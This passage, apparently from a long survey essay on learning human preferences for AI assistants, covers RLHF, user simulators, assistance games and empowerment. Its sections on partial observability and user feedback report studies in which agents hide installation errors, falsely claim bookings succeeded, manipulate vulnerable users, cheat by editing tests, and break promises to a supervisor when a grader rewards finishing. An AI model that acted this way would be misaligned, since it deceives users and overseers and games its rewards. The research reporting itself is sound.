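A company can't easily ask several users to judge the same private conversation, but it can collect many labels from each user. Cai and Li show users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. To measure attentiveness, they alternate between estimating how attentive each user is likely to be, given the mix of users, and updating the mix from those estimates. Suppose half of all users judge carefully and pick the stronger model's answer 70% of the time, while the other half click at random. A user who picks the stronger model's answer 18 times out of 25 then has a 92% probability of being careful. For a user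 who picks it 70 times out of 100, the probability is above 99.9%. Cai and Li prove that the estimated mix approaches the true one as the numbers of users and labels grow, provided the developer knows how often careful users prefer the stronger model and this rate is the same for everyone.

People also disagree because they want different things, and more labels don't help with that. Suppose 60% of programmers always prefer short suggestions and 40% always prefer whole functions. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on their pooled choices learns that a short suggestion is worth log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, more than a long one. A million more labels would make this estimate more precise, but an agent that maximises the learned reward would still give everyone short suggestions. The model would also learn 0.41 if every programmer were nearly indifferent and chose the short suggestion 60%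 of the time. The developer therefore can't tell from the pooled labels whether the agent is disappointing two users in five or hardly anyone, and needs labels that record who gave them.

Jin and colleagues include the criterion in the reward model's input, so that the same pair can get opposite labels under different criteria. They trained such a model on 248,000 ordinary comparisons and 69,000 that came with a written preference. On their benchmark, it matched the human label for 73.7% of pairs when they left out ties and 65.4% when they included them. A reward model like this can serve people with different tastes, but each user's criterion still has to be identified.

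### What the rater cannot see

Someone who asks an agent to install software usually sees a log or a summary, not everything the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. In their main example, the agent can hide a failed installation by suppressing error messages in the log. The rater chooses between logs in the usual noisily rational way, but based on what they believe happened.

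Suppose an installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10 to the user, a failure with a visible error is worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −7 because the user finds out later. Installing openly is then worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5

on average, and installing with errors hidden is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 7 = 1.5. But after a hidden failure, the rater sees a log that doesn't mention the package, and may think the agent never tried to install it, which would be worth 0. If the rater gives a hidden failure a probability of only 10%, the silent log looks as if it is worth −0.7. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 4.65, and the agent learns to do it. Installing openly looks better only if the rater puts the probability of a hidden failure above 71%.

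Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when an agent scores better by making the rater overestimate its work. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up something of real value so that the rater won't underestimate its work. For example, if raters distrust short logs, the agent may add details that the user doesn't want to read. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best but isn't the best must show at least one of these failures.

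The proof is mostly arithmetic. How good a policy looks equals how good it is, plus the rater's average overestimate, minus their average underestimate. If one policy looks better than another but is worse, its overestimate must be larger or its underestimate smaller. In a simulation of the installation task, the agent switched between hiding and showing errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

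More comparisons would not help, because the theorem already assumes an unlimited number of them. A developer could instead model what the rater sees and believes, but even a perfect model can leave the reward undetermined. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so comparisons reveal only an average value for the two cases. A reward function that strongly favours succeeding with errors suppressed can therefore fit every label. Unlike potential shaping, described earlier, this ambiguity can change which policy is best in the original environment.

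Lang and colleagues modelled the rater's view in four small settings where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong policy. The agent then learned the right policy in three, though they attribute one success to luck because the labels did not determine the answer. Their rater was a program whose beliefs they knew exactly. With real people, the developer would have to estimate those beliefs, so the human model could be wrong in another way. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward, but only when the labels leave no ambiguity.

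Showing raters more of the record may be simpler. Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgements of partial records with a few expensive judgements of complete ones. The problem matters in practice for coding agents. Developers in Tang and colleagues' sessions often complained that agents had misreported their own work, although it isn't clear from the logs whether training on human ratings taught them to do so.

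### Approval now and regret later

A rater who sees everything can still judge too early. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by researchers at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or having acted against their own values.

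A small model first filtered out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales.

| Type of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI supports a questionable belief | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information |
| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks the AI what is right or wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI |
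| Action distortion | The user hands over some significant decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life |

The researchers rated potential rather than actual harm because a transcript seldom shows what a person values or what they do next. On a test set, more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's rating, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale.

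Severe cases were rare. The most common type, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types each had a rate between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development.

In most of these cases, the users asked the AI to judge or decide for them, so this is not takeover as defined here. Some of them later wished they had decided for themselves. In one group of about 50 conversations, people had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many quickly regretted it because the words did not feel like theirs. In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values. They regard this as a lower bound, since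 someone who regrets taking advice may never return to say so.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three types, and to those in which the user had visibly come to believe something false. But approval was well below average when there were signs that the user had already acted or made a judgement against their own values.

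That last result is partly circular, because the signs often included expressions of regret. Even so, it suggests that people rate this kind of help differently once they know how it turned out, and most ratings come before then. The comparison is also limited because users choose whether to leave a rating, the rating covers the whole conversation, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply. Some people may also like deferring to an AI and be right that it suits them.

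A company doesn't have to train on raw thumbs-up data, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (another name for a reward model). It was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to produce one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which replies were disempowering. For example, a reply counted as disempowering if it directly answered a question about the user's own values instead of turning the question back to those values.

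The researchers then had the preference model choose the best of a growing number of replies, up to 32. If it tended to score disempowering replies higher, they would become more common among its choices as the number grew, and if it tended to score them lower, they would become less common. Their frequency changed little. The preference model was therefore less worrying than the raw ratings suggest, but it didn't correct the problem either. The judge sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference, and the prompts were artificial. Choosing among 32 replies is also much weaker pressure than a full run of reinforcement learning.

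More ratings of the same kind would only measure immediate approval more precisely. To learn about later results, a developer has to ask people again after some time or simulate what happens next. Wu and colleagues used simulation when they rewarded an assistant for how the whole conversation went.

### Learning to please the rater

Training also changes how much harm a flaw in the feedback does, because the agent tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, already safety-trained model, talk to simulated users who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They trained it on those reactions, then repeated the cycle with the new version.

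In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly to hearing about the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned deceptive inflation, either saying that the booking had gone through or talking the user out of the trip by raising doubts about things like the weather.

In another setting, users discussed personal problems such as the temptation to take drugs. Most of them rewarded sound advice, but some rewarded encouragement, and their descriptions hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when these people made up only 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them and encourage the harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else proper advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would have found at least 98% of them unaffected.

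Two attempted remedies worked poorly. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the assistant sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. Williams and colleagues designed the feedback to be exploitable, so their results show what a model can learn from exploitable users but not how common they are among real users.

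Newer research tests whether a model has learned to seek the grader's approval in general. This is hard to detect because such a model behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguish the two kinds of model by changing what the model believes. They generate thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and style guides, and fine-tune two copies of the same model on them. One copy learns that the grader prefers one way of writing a list in Python and users prefer another, and the other copy learns the reverse. If each copy then writes lists the way it believes the grader prefers, the model gives more weight to the grader than to users.

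The effect size is the difference in how often the two copies use a given style. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the difference was 29 percentage points in favour of the grader over users. It was 83 points in a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where the model learned to cheat by editing the tests. The same kind of training raised the difference only from 0 to 7 points in another model, Kimi K2.5.

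Højmark and colleagues also tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one long training run that included no safety training. Over the run, the model's answers increasingly favored the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership. When the documents set users against the leadership, the balance of its answers changed comparatively little.

They then tried the method on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set claimed the opposite.

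| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An assistant that behaved like the late version would leave its user in control only while it expected the grader to reward doing so.

The grader in these documents is a program that scores code, not a human rater, so the results bear on human feedback only indirectly. They also come from short tasks and a single training run, using versions of the models without the safety training that released models receive. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but a model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They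 think this model had not learned its role well. Later models also show signs of the same tendency. They cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

More labels can correct random errors in a reward model, but they don't stop an agent from seeking the rater's approval instead of serving the user. An agent that seeks approval and one that serves the user score the same when the rater's judgement matches what the user wants. When the two differ, the label reflects the rater's judgement, so the agent that seeks approval scores higher. Only better judgements, from raters who see more or judge later, would change which agent scores higher.

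### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Simulated users cost far less than people, but an agent can learn to score well with a simulator without being more helpful, just as it can with a human rater. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters by training the same small assistant with different simulated users and then having real people try the resulting versions.

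The most common simulator is a language model instructed to play a user with a certain goal. Suh and colleagues compared this with a model they had fine-tuned on the user messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots. All the simulators started from the same model, and the same two language models scored the conversations during training, so only the simulated user differed.

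In the main test, 283 people worked on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement over at least five turns, choosing the better of two assistants' replies at each turn. Suh and colleagues also ran an automatic test on 1,024 real conversations, where each assistant wrote the next reply and other language models graded it against a checklist. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the one it started from.

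| Simulated user in training | Automatic test | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing model, real opening messages | 59.9% | not tested |
| Role-playing model, assigned personalities | 61.3% | not tested |
| Model fitted to real users | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the plain role-playing model made no detectable difference to real people's preferences, since 50.6% is well within the margin of error of an even split. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they preferred the one trained with the fitted simulator 57.3% of the time.

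A developer who tested only with the role-playing simulator would have missed this. In conversations with that simulator, the assistant trained on it improved from 68.5 to 88.5 points out of 100. When the fitted simulator played the user, the same assistant scored 72.9, while the assistant trained with the fitted simulator scored 82.5. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and to write clear, well-organised messages, so an assistant trained only with them doesn't learn to deal with real users, who leave things out, rephrase confusingly and get frustrated.

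Using a larger model to play the user didn't help significantly, but increasing the fitted simulator's size from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the trained assistant's win rate on the automatic test from 67.9% to 75.0%. More computing power therefore seems to help only if the simulator has real behaviour to learn from.

This weakens some of the evidence for training methods that rely on role-playing users, but does not overturn it. Wu and colleagues' assistant learned from a role-playing user and still helped the people who tried it. The choice of simulator may also matter less for programming. In Suh and colleagues' automatic test, the fitted simulator had its largest advantage in creative writing and no significant advantage in coding or maths.

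The fitted simulator could also become less realistic as assistants change, because it learned from conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Suh and colleagues checked this with a second simulator, fitted to conversations from a different period and with different assistants. The assistant trained with the first simulator still did best, with 82.8 points against 76.8 for the runner-up. This suggests that its advantage holds when people write to chatbots differently. But WildChat contains only what people typed, so a simulator fitted to it can't show what they failed to notice or came to regret. The participants' choices have the same limit, because they picked the reply they liked better at that moment.

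Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, try to supply some of the information missing from the records. Their program gives each simulated user beliefs, goals and moods that change during the conversation. A second model that sees all of these writes the ideal reply, and the assistant learns to produce that reply from the conversation alone. Three open models trained this way improved by 27 to 41 percentage points at writing answers that respect a user's stated preferences. On a test of reasoning about what people believe and will do, two of the three improved and one got worse.

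No real person took part in these tests. The researchers describe the simulated beliefs and goals as program settings, not measurements of anyone's mind, so an assistant trained on them learns to help simulated users. More simulated conversations would not show whether real users want the same help.

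## Does it help to train the agent as a partner who does not know the goal?

With the methods described so far, developers collect evidence about people before putting the agent to work. In an assistance game, finding out what the person wants is part of the agent's job. The agent trains with a simulated person whose goal determines the agent's reward, but it never sees that goal.

### A planning problem with one hidden part

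*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) calls this a hidden-goal problem. At the start of each task, the person picks a goal from a known set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to find. The person and the assistant then take turns, and the assistant sees everything except the goal. The person follows a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, that depends on the state and the goal.

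Because that policy is fixed, the agent can treat the person as part of its surroundings, with only the person's goal hidden. The game then becomes a planning problem for a single decision-maker, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the agent can act as well as possible without remembering everything that has happened, as long as it knows the current state and its belief, meaning the probability it gives to each goal. In the ten-block wall, for example, it needs to know only that six blocks have been placed and that it gives design A a 60% probability.

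Planning is still hard, because a plan has to cover every belief the agent might reach. Fern and colleagues prove that finding the best plan is in general as hard as solving any POMDP of the same size, even when every action has a deterministic outcome. Their proof relies on cases where the person's actions reveal almost nothing about their goal until the task is over, and such cases are rare in practice.

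They also study an easier version, in which the assistant offers one action at a time. The person accepts an offer that suits their goal, which earns a bonus of 1, and ignores any other offer without penalty. Simply offering the most probable next action works well here. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely goals and the person always acts the same way for a given goal. Whenever an offer is wrong, the action the person took instead had a probability of at most one half, so seeing it at least doubles the probability of the true goal. That probability starts at 1 in 1,000 and can double at most nine times without exceeding 1, so the assistant makes at most nine wrong offers, however long the task is. Code completion resembles this version, except that reading a wrong suggestion takes effort.

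### Asking, waiting and guessing

An agent that settles on a reward before it starts work gains nothing by asking a question, because the answer can't change what it does, but an agent that plans with its belief about the reward can compare asking with the alternatives. In the wall task, it places the six shared blocks whether or not it asks, since they are right for both designs. Suppose that asking "A or B?" then takes the person as much effort as half an action. The table shows the average number of actions each choice saves over the whole wall, ignoring the effort of checking the agent's blocks.

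| What the agent does after six blocks | 60% sure of A | 90% sure of A |
|---|---|---|
| Places four A blocks without looking | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| Waits for the person to place the seventh | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Places A's seventh block and watches | 9.2 | 9.8 |
| Asks, then finishes the wall | 9.5 | 9.5 |

At 60%, asking is the best choice. At 90%, asking wastes the person's time, because they will rarely have to correct the guess. If a question used up a whole action, asking would save 9 actions and would never beat guessing and watching. A developer doesn't have to program a rule about when to ask, because this behavior follows from the shared reward and the agent's uncertainty.

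### How AssistanceZero works

The wall has two possible designs, but Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game has far too many possible houses for their agent to keep a probability for each. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, instead separately predicts the block at each of the 1,100 positions in the building area, giving a probability to each of ten block types, including air.

These predictions come from a neural network whose input is the history of the game so far. It also predicts the person's next action, suggests actions for the assistant, and estimates the total reward still to come. AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, uses only the last two outputs. It doesn't need the others because the rules of a board game determine the result of every move, whereas the result of helping depends on the person's goal and on what they do next.

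Before each move, the program explores possible futures with a tree search. In each simulation, it picks an action for the assistant, favouring those that the network suggests or that did well in earlier simulations, and draws a response from the person's predicted actions. It works out the new state of the house and estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted blocks. For example, if there is a 70% chance that a block belongs in some position and a 30% chance that the position should stay empty, the estimated reward for placing the block is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The program repeats these steps until it reaches a situation new to the search, where it uses the network's estimate instead of simulating the rest of the game. After 100 simulations, it usually chooses the action it has tried most often.

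The developers train the network on games with a simulated person. Because they know the true house and the person's moves, they can train the network to predict both. They also train it to suggest the actions that the search preferred. The goal predictions tended to fit the most recent houses too closely, so the developers added a penalty for departing from earlier predictions. Without this penalty, the assistant's share of the building fell from 25% to 18%.

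With one simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house. PPO learned to do almost nothing in the same game, and reached only 7.2% with a modified reward and an extra training signal. Setting up the task as an assistance game is therefore not enough. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. AssistanceZero's search seems to matter mainly during training, since switching it off afterwards made no difference.

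### Choosing a simulated person

Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning, three imitated recordings of real players, and three combined imitation with planning. The recordings came from 18 sessions with five people, and half of the sessions included a human helper. The table shows one model of each kind. A log loss of 1.98 means the model typically gave the player's real next action a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 12.23 means a probability of about one in 200,000.

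| Human model | Log loss on players building alone | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real players | – | 80% |

The model trained by reinforcement learning built too fast and in ways that no real player would. Pure imitation predicted single actions best but built too slowly, probably because of compounding error. Imitation with planning predicted them nearly as well and built at a human pace. It also tended to produce the best assistants, and these worked well with the other simulated people. Assistants trained with the two reinforcement-learning models did worst.

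### How much did the assistant help?

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues used the model that combined imitation with planning.

| Assistant | Share of house it built | Simulated person's building actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Imitates people building alone | 2.3% | 240 |
| Fine-tuned on human helpers | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

They then tested the assistants with 16 real players. After a practice round, each player built the same house four times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an experienced human helper who could not see the plan. The order of these conditions varied. On a scale from 1 to 5, players rated the helpfulness of the fine-tuned assistant at 1.7, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the human at 4.0. Players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed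 that AssistanceZero removed a whole group of wrong blocks after they had broken one or two.

This is good evidence that the method produces a useful helper, but weaker evidence about imitation. The fine-tuned assistant had very few examples of human help to learn from, although the researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings to make the most of them, whereas AssistanceZero practised over hundreds of rounds of simulated games. The two assistants also differ in several other ways, since only AssistanceZero had a reward, a partner to practise with and a search to learn from.

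Laidlaw and colleagues left RLHF, the other main method, out of the comparison because people would have had to compare single actions. More than half of an assistant's actions are movements, and people can't easily judge whether a step to the left is more helpful than a step up. The imitation-trained assistant failed by being too passive, so the result shows that AssistanceZero can overcome passivity but doesn't show that it avoids takeover.

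Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how to apply the idea to language models. Messages would be the actions, a written task description would be the hidden goal, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the task was done. CollabLLM, which is also trained with a simulated user, is already close to this. In a coding version, the reward could depend on tests that the user can't see, so the assistant would be rewarded for finding bugs the user had missed, not for hiding them.

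### When is a question worth its cost?

Language-model assistants can also list several answers instead of asking or guessing. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, train a model to choose among these options when it knows what each one costs the user. The reward for a conversation is

accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer),

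with accuracy measured from 0 to 100. One of their examples is the question of how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. If both readings are equally likely and a wrong guess scores nothing, guessing earns 50 on average. With α at 30, asking earns 70. If covering both teams takes ten extra words and β is 2, listing both answers earns 80. (The words that every answer needs are left out here.) Raise α to 60 and β to 6, and guessing becomes the best choice.

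A lucky guess scores higher than a correct answer reached by asking a question, so training on the highest-scoring conversations would teach the model to guess. Berant and colleagues avoid this by finding the sequence of actions, such as asking and then answering, that scores best on average over all the readings of a request. They then train the model only on conversations that follow this sequence. The trained model adjusted its behaviour to the stated costs, including costs it had not seen in training. Models that only received instructions did not adjust to the costs, even when told to reason about them first. The developer still has to supply α and β, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring them from a user's behaviour to later work.

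*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a program that behaves similarly without any training. It prompts a language model for a few possible meanings of the user's request and weights each one. For each question it might ask, it simulates the user's answer under each meaning, updates the weights, and estimates how good its best response would then be. It asks only if this estimate, minus a penalty for the question and answer, is higher than the value of acting now.

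This differs from asking the question that reduces uncertainty most. If the builder wants the wall for either a garden or a yard, and the blocks are the same for both, asking which one provides a full bit of information but doesn't change what the agent should build. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, a version of REVOIR that valued information for its own sake answered about as accurately as REVOIR itself but asked noticeably more questions.

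On a benchmark of cooking tasks in which simulated users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it could consult examples of other users. A model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let ordinary reasoning models reason for longer about ambiguous questions, the models asked for clarification less and did not consistently answer better.

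REVOIR also accounts for users who may correct a wrong answer without being asked, as the person does when the agent guesses the seventh block and watches. When simulated users could do this, REVOIR was the only method tested that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. But it looks only one exchange ahead, and no real person used it in these tests.

People may not supply corrections so reliably. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI model picks it from 24 similar ones. Three OpenAI models asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, although they reported more uncertainty about vaguer instructions when asked directly. In a separate study, 210 people judged recorded turns, and those who saw only the model's usual message, and not the board, accepted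 78% of the wrong placements.

If a builder in the wall task overlooked wrong blocks that often, and never objected to a right one, the agent could learn little from their silence. After it placed A's seventh block and heard nothing, the probability of A would rise only from 0.60 to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.78) = 0.66.

In the puzzle study, acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36% when the message described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt on exactly the turns where the model was wrong. A real assistant would not have that information. When the expressions of doubt were based on the model's own uncertainty instead, people did not make better decisions. A builder can see the wall, so 78% is probably too pessimistic for that task, but it may be more accurate for an agent that edits many files at once.

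### People who act so as to be understood

Treating the person as part of the surroundings ignores the possibility that they will act differently to help the agent understand. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the person as a second player and look for the best pair of policies. In one of their examples, a person makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to the person and a staple 0.48. Someone working alone would make two paperclips. A robot that expects the person to act as if alone, and starts with no knowledge of their preferences, would infer a strong preference for paperclips and make 90 of them, for a total value of 47.8. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.04 on their own items, but the robot infers that they value the two about equally and makes 50 of each, which raises the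 total to 51.

An expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach, even when the learner expects one. Developers who assume that users act as they would alone may misread users who are trying to communicate.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show how serious this can be. In their block-building task, two blocks are in place and two remain. The wide shape needs both at the side, and the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Someone building the wide shape alone has to place the next block at the side, but someone building the tall shape could start with either. If the robot gives the wide shape a probability of *b* and then sees a block at the side, its new probability is

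*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*) × ½) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

The person can't raise the robot's belief above this limit, however carefully they act. If *b* is 0.2, the robot's belief that the person wants the wide shape reaches only 0.33, so it places the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person places a block on top in protest, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side. Whenever *b* is below one third, the person can't get the wide shape.

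The robot can solve this problem by expecting the person to choose moves that reveal their goal. Someone who wants the tall shape would do best to place a block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean they want the wide shape. Researchers call the person's choice pedagogic and the robot's interpretation pragmatic. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible strategies if every goal has a move that identifies it and the person loses nothing by making that move. The proof assumes that the person always makes their best move.

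The result depends on people following the convention. Suppose that *b* is 0.2 and correct, but people who want the tall shape still place a block at the side half the time, out of habit. The pragmatic robot will finish the wrong shape in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of sessions, compared with 20% for the ordinary robot. It does better only if those people place the block at the side less than a quarter of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the pragmatic robot still leaves the person more in control, because a person who learns the convention can get either shape whatever the robot believed at first. They tested this only by calculation, so it isn't clear how quickly people would learn.

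Computing the best pair of policies is also much harder than planning around a fixed human model, because at each step the plan must specify an action for every goal the person might have. With 20 goals and five actions, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, possible combinations at each step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that is exponentially faster and doesn't assume the person is rational.

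A person and an agent could also learn to understand each other through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game with many short rounds. In each round, the person has a new preference and acts, the agent responds to the action, and both see the reward. The paper gives the first efficient algorithms with a guarantee for this game. Over time, the person and agent earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every such game, unless a widely held conjecture about hard computing problems is false.

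Learning can be slow, however, because halving the remaining shortfall per round can take 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand. The guarantee also requires the person to follow an algorithm, and it doesn't cover preferences that change in response to earlier rounds. The result is probably more useful as a limit on what any assistant can guarantee than as a description of how people would learn.

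### Where do the human model and the list of goals come from?

An agent in an assistance game interprets everything a person does through its human model, so it is as vulnerable to errors in that model as any method that infers a reward. Chan and colleagues' robots did more harm than good when they treated people who were still learning their preferences as if they already knew them. The Minecraft results are more encouraging, since 18 recorded sessions were enough to build an assistant that helped real players. But those players could see a plan of the house and wanted only to finish it. In conversation, people can do many more things that a human model fails to predict, and Suh and colleagues' results suggest that a language model told to play the user is a poor substitute for real users.

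The agent also needs a prior over goals. In the Minecraft game, the test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses. A programmer's next project may not resemble anything in a developer's collection. If the agent's prior in the wall task includes only designs A and B, and the person wants a third design, the agent cannot infer it from any sequence of actions, because a goal that starts with zero probability stays at zero after every update. A developer can reserve some probability for "something else" and have the agent wait or ask when that becomes likely. REVOIR can add new meanings after each message because a language model proposes them, but their weights are only that model's estimates of how well they fit the conversation.

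Working alongside the person can resolve some of the ambiguity that solo demonstrations leave. For instance, the agent can offer to place the last four blocks and see whether the person accepts. But it can't distinguish between two people who would react the same way to everything it might do, such as one who is glad of the help and one who minds but is too polite to object.

The Minecraft reward does not depend on that difference, so an assistant that plays the game perfectly builds as much of the house as it can. To train an assistant that leaves some of the building to people who want to do it, a developer would have to include that wish among the possible goals and give the simulated person a realistic way of showing it.

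## Can an agent help without inferring what the person wants?

An agent in an assistance game can only help with goals that its developer or a model included. Another approach leaves goals out and trains the agent to give the person more control over what happens next. Researchers usually measure that control as empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005.

### Measuring influence in bits

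Empowerment is the largest mutual information that a person's actions can have with a later state. Mutual information is

(uncertainty about the later state) − (uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the person's actions),

and "largest" means that the calculation assumes the person chooses actions in whatever way gives them the most influence.

Suppose a user can push a joystick left or right. If the robot arm always obeys, seeing the joystick removes one bit of uncertainty about where the arm will go, so the user's empowerment is 1 bit. If the arm goes the wrong way 12% of the time, 0.53 bits of uncertainty remain even after seeing the joystick, and empowerment falls to 0.47 bits. If software overrides the joystick and always moves the arm left, empowerment is zero, even if the user wanted to go left.

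When the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the person can reach. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the example of a robot that controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, B and C lead to different rooms, and D leads to the same room as C. With all the doors shut, the person can only stay put, so their empowerment is 0 bits. Opening B gives them two possible places, or 1 bit, and opening C as well gives them three, or 1.58 bits. Opening A and D too adds nothing. A robot that tried to infer the person's goal might open only B when they wanted to go through C.

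### Clearing a path

AvE (Assistance via Empowerment) adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a chosen weight, to any other reward the agent has. Du and colleagues describe a person trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry the person through or move the objects aside, and Du and colleagues want an agent that clears the path and lets the person walk.

One experiment tested this on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't observe the person's goal. The assistants it was compared with inferred the goal from the person's moves. The table shows how often the person reached the goal.

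| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 100% |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92% | 55% |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 90% | 50% |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then stopped beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither moved again. But with a short and correct list of goals, inference was faster than maximising empowerment. In the centre, the person needed an average of 2.6 steps with inference and 4.8 with empowerment.

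Du and colleagues also had 20 people play Lunar Lander, a difficult game about landing a spacecraft between two flags, with a software copilot that could override their commands. The copilot earned a reward for landing in the right place but couldn't see where that was. Computing empowerment would have been too slow, so the researchers simulated ten random continuations from each state and gave the copilot a bonus if the lander's final positions were widely spread. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one trained without the bonus. The copilot had learned to slow and steady the lander, which made it easier to steer.

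When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot kept the lander hovering and stopped the player from landing, because a lander in the air can still go anywhere, unlike one on the ground.

### From possible influence to actual influence

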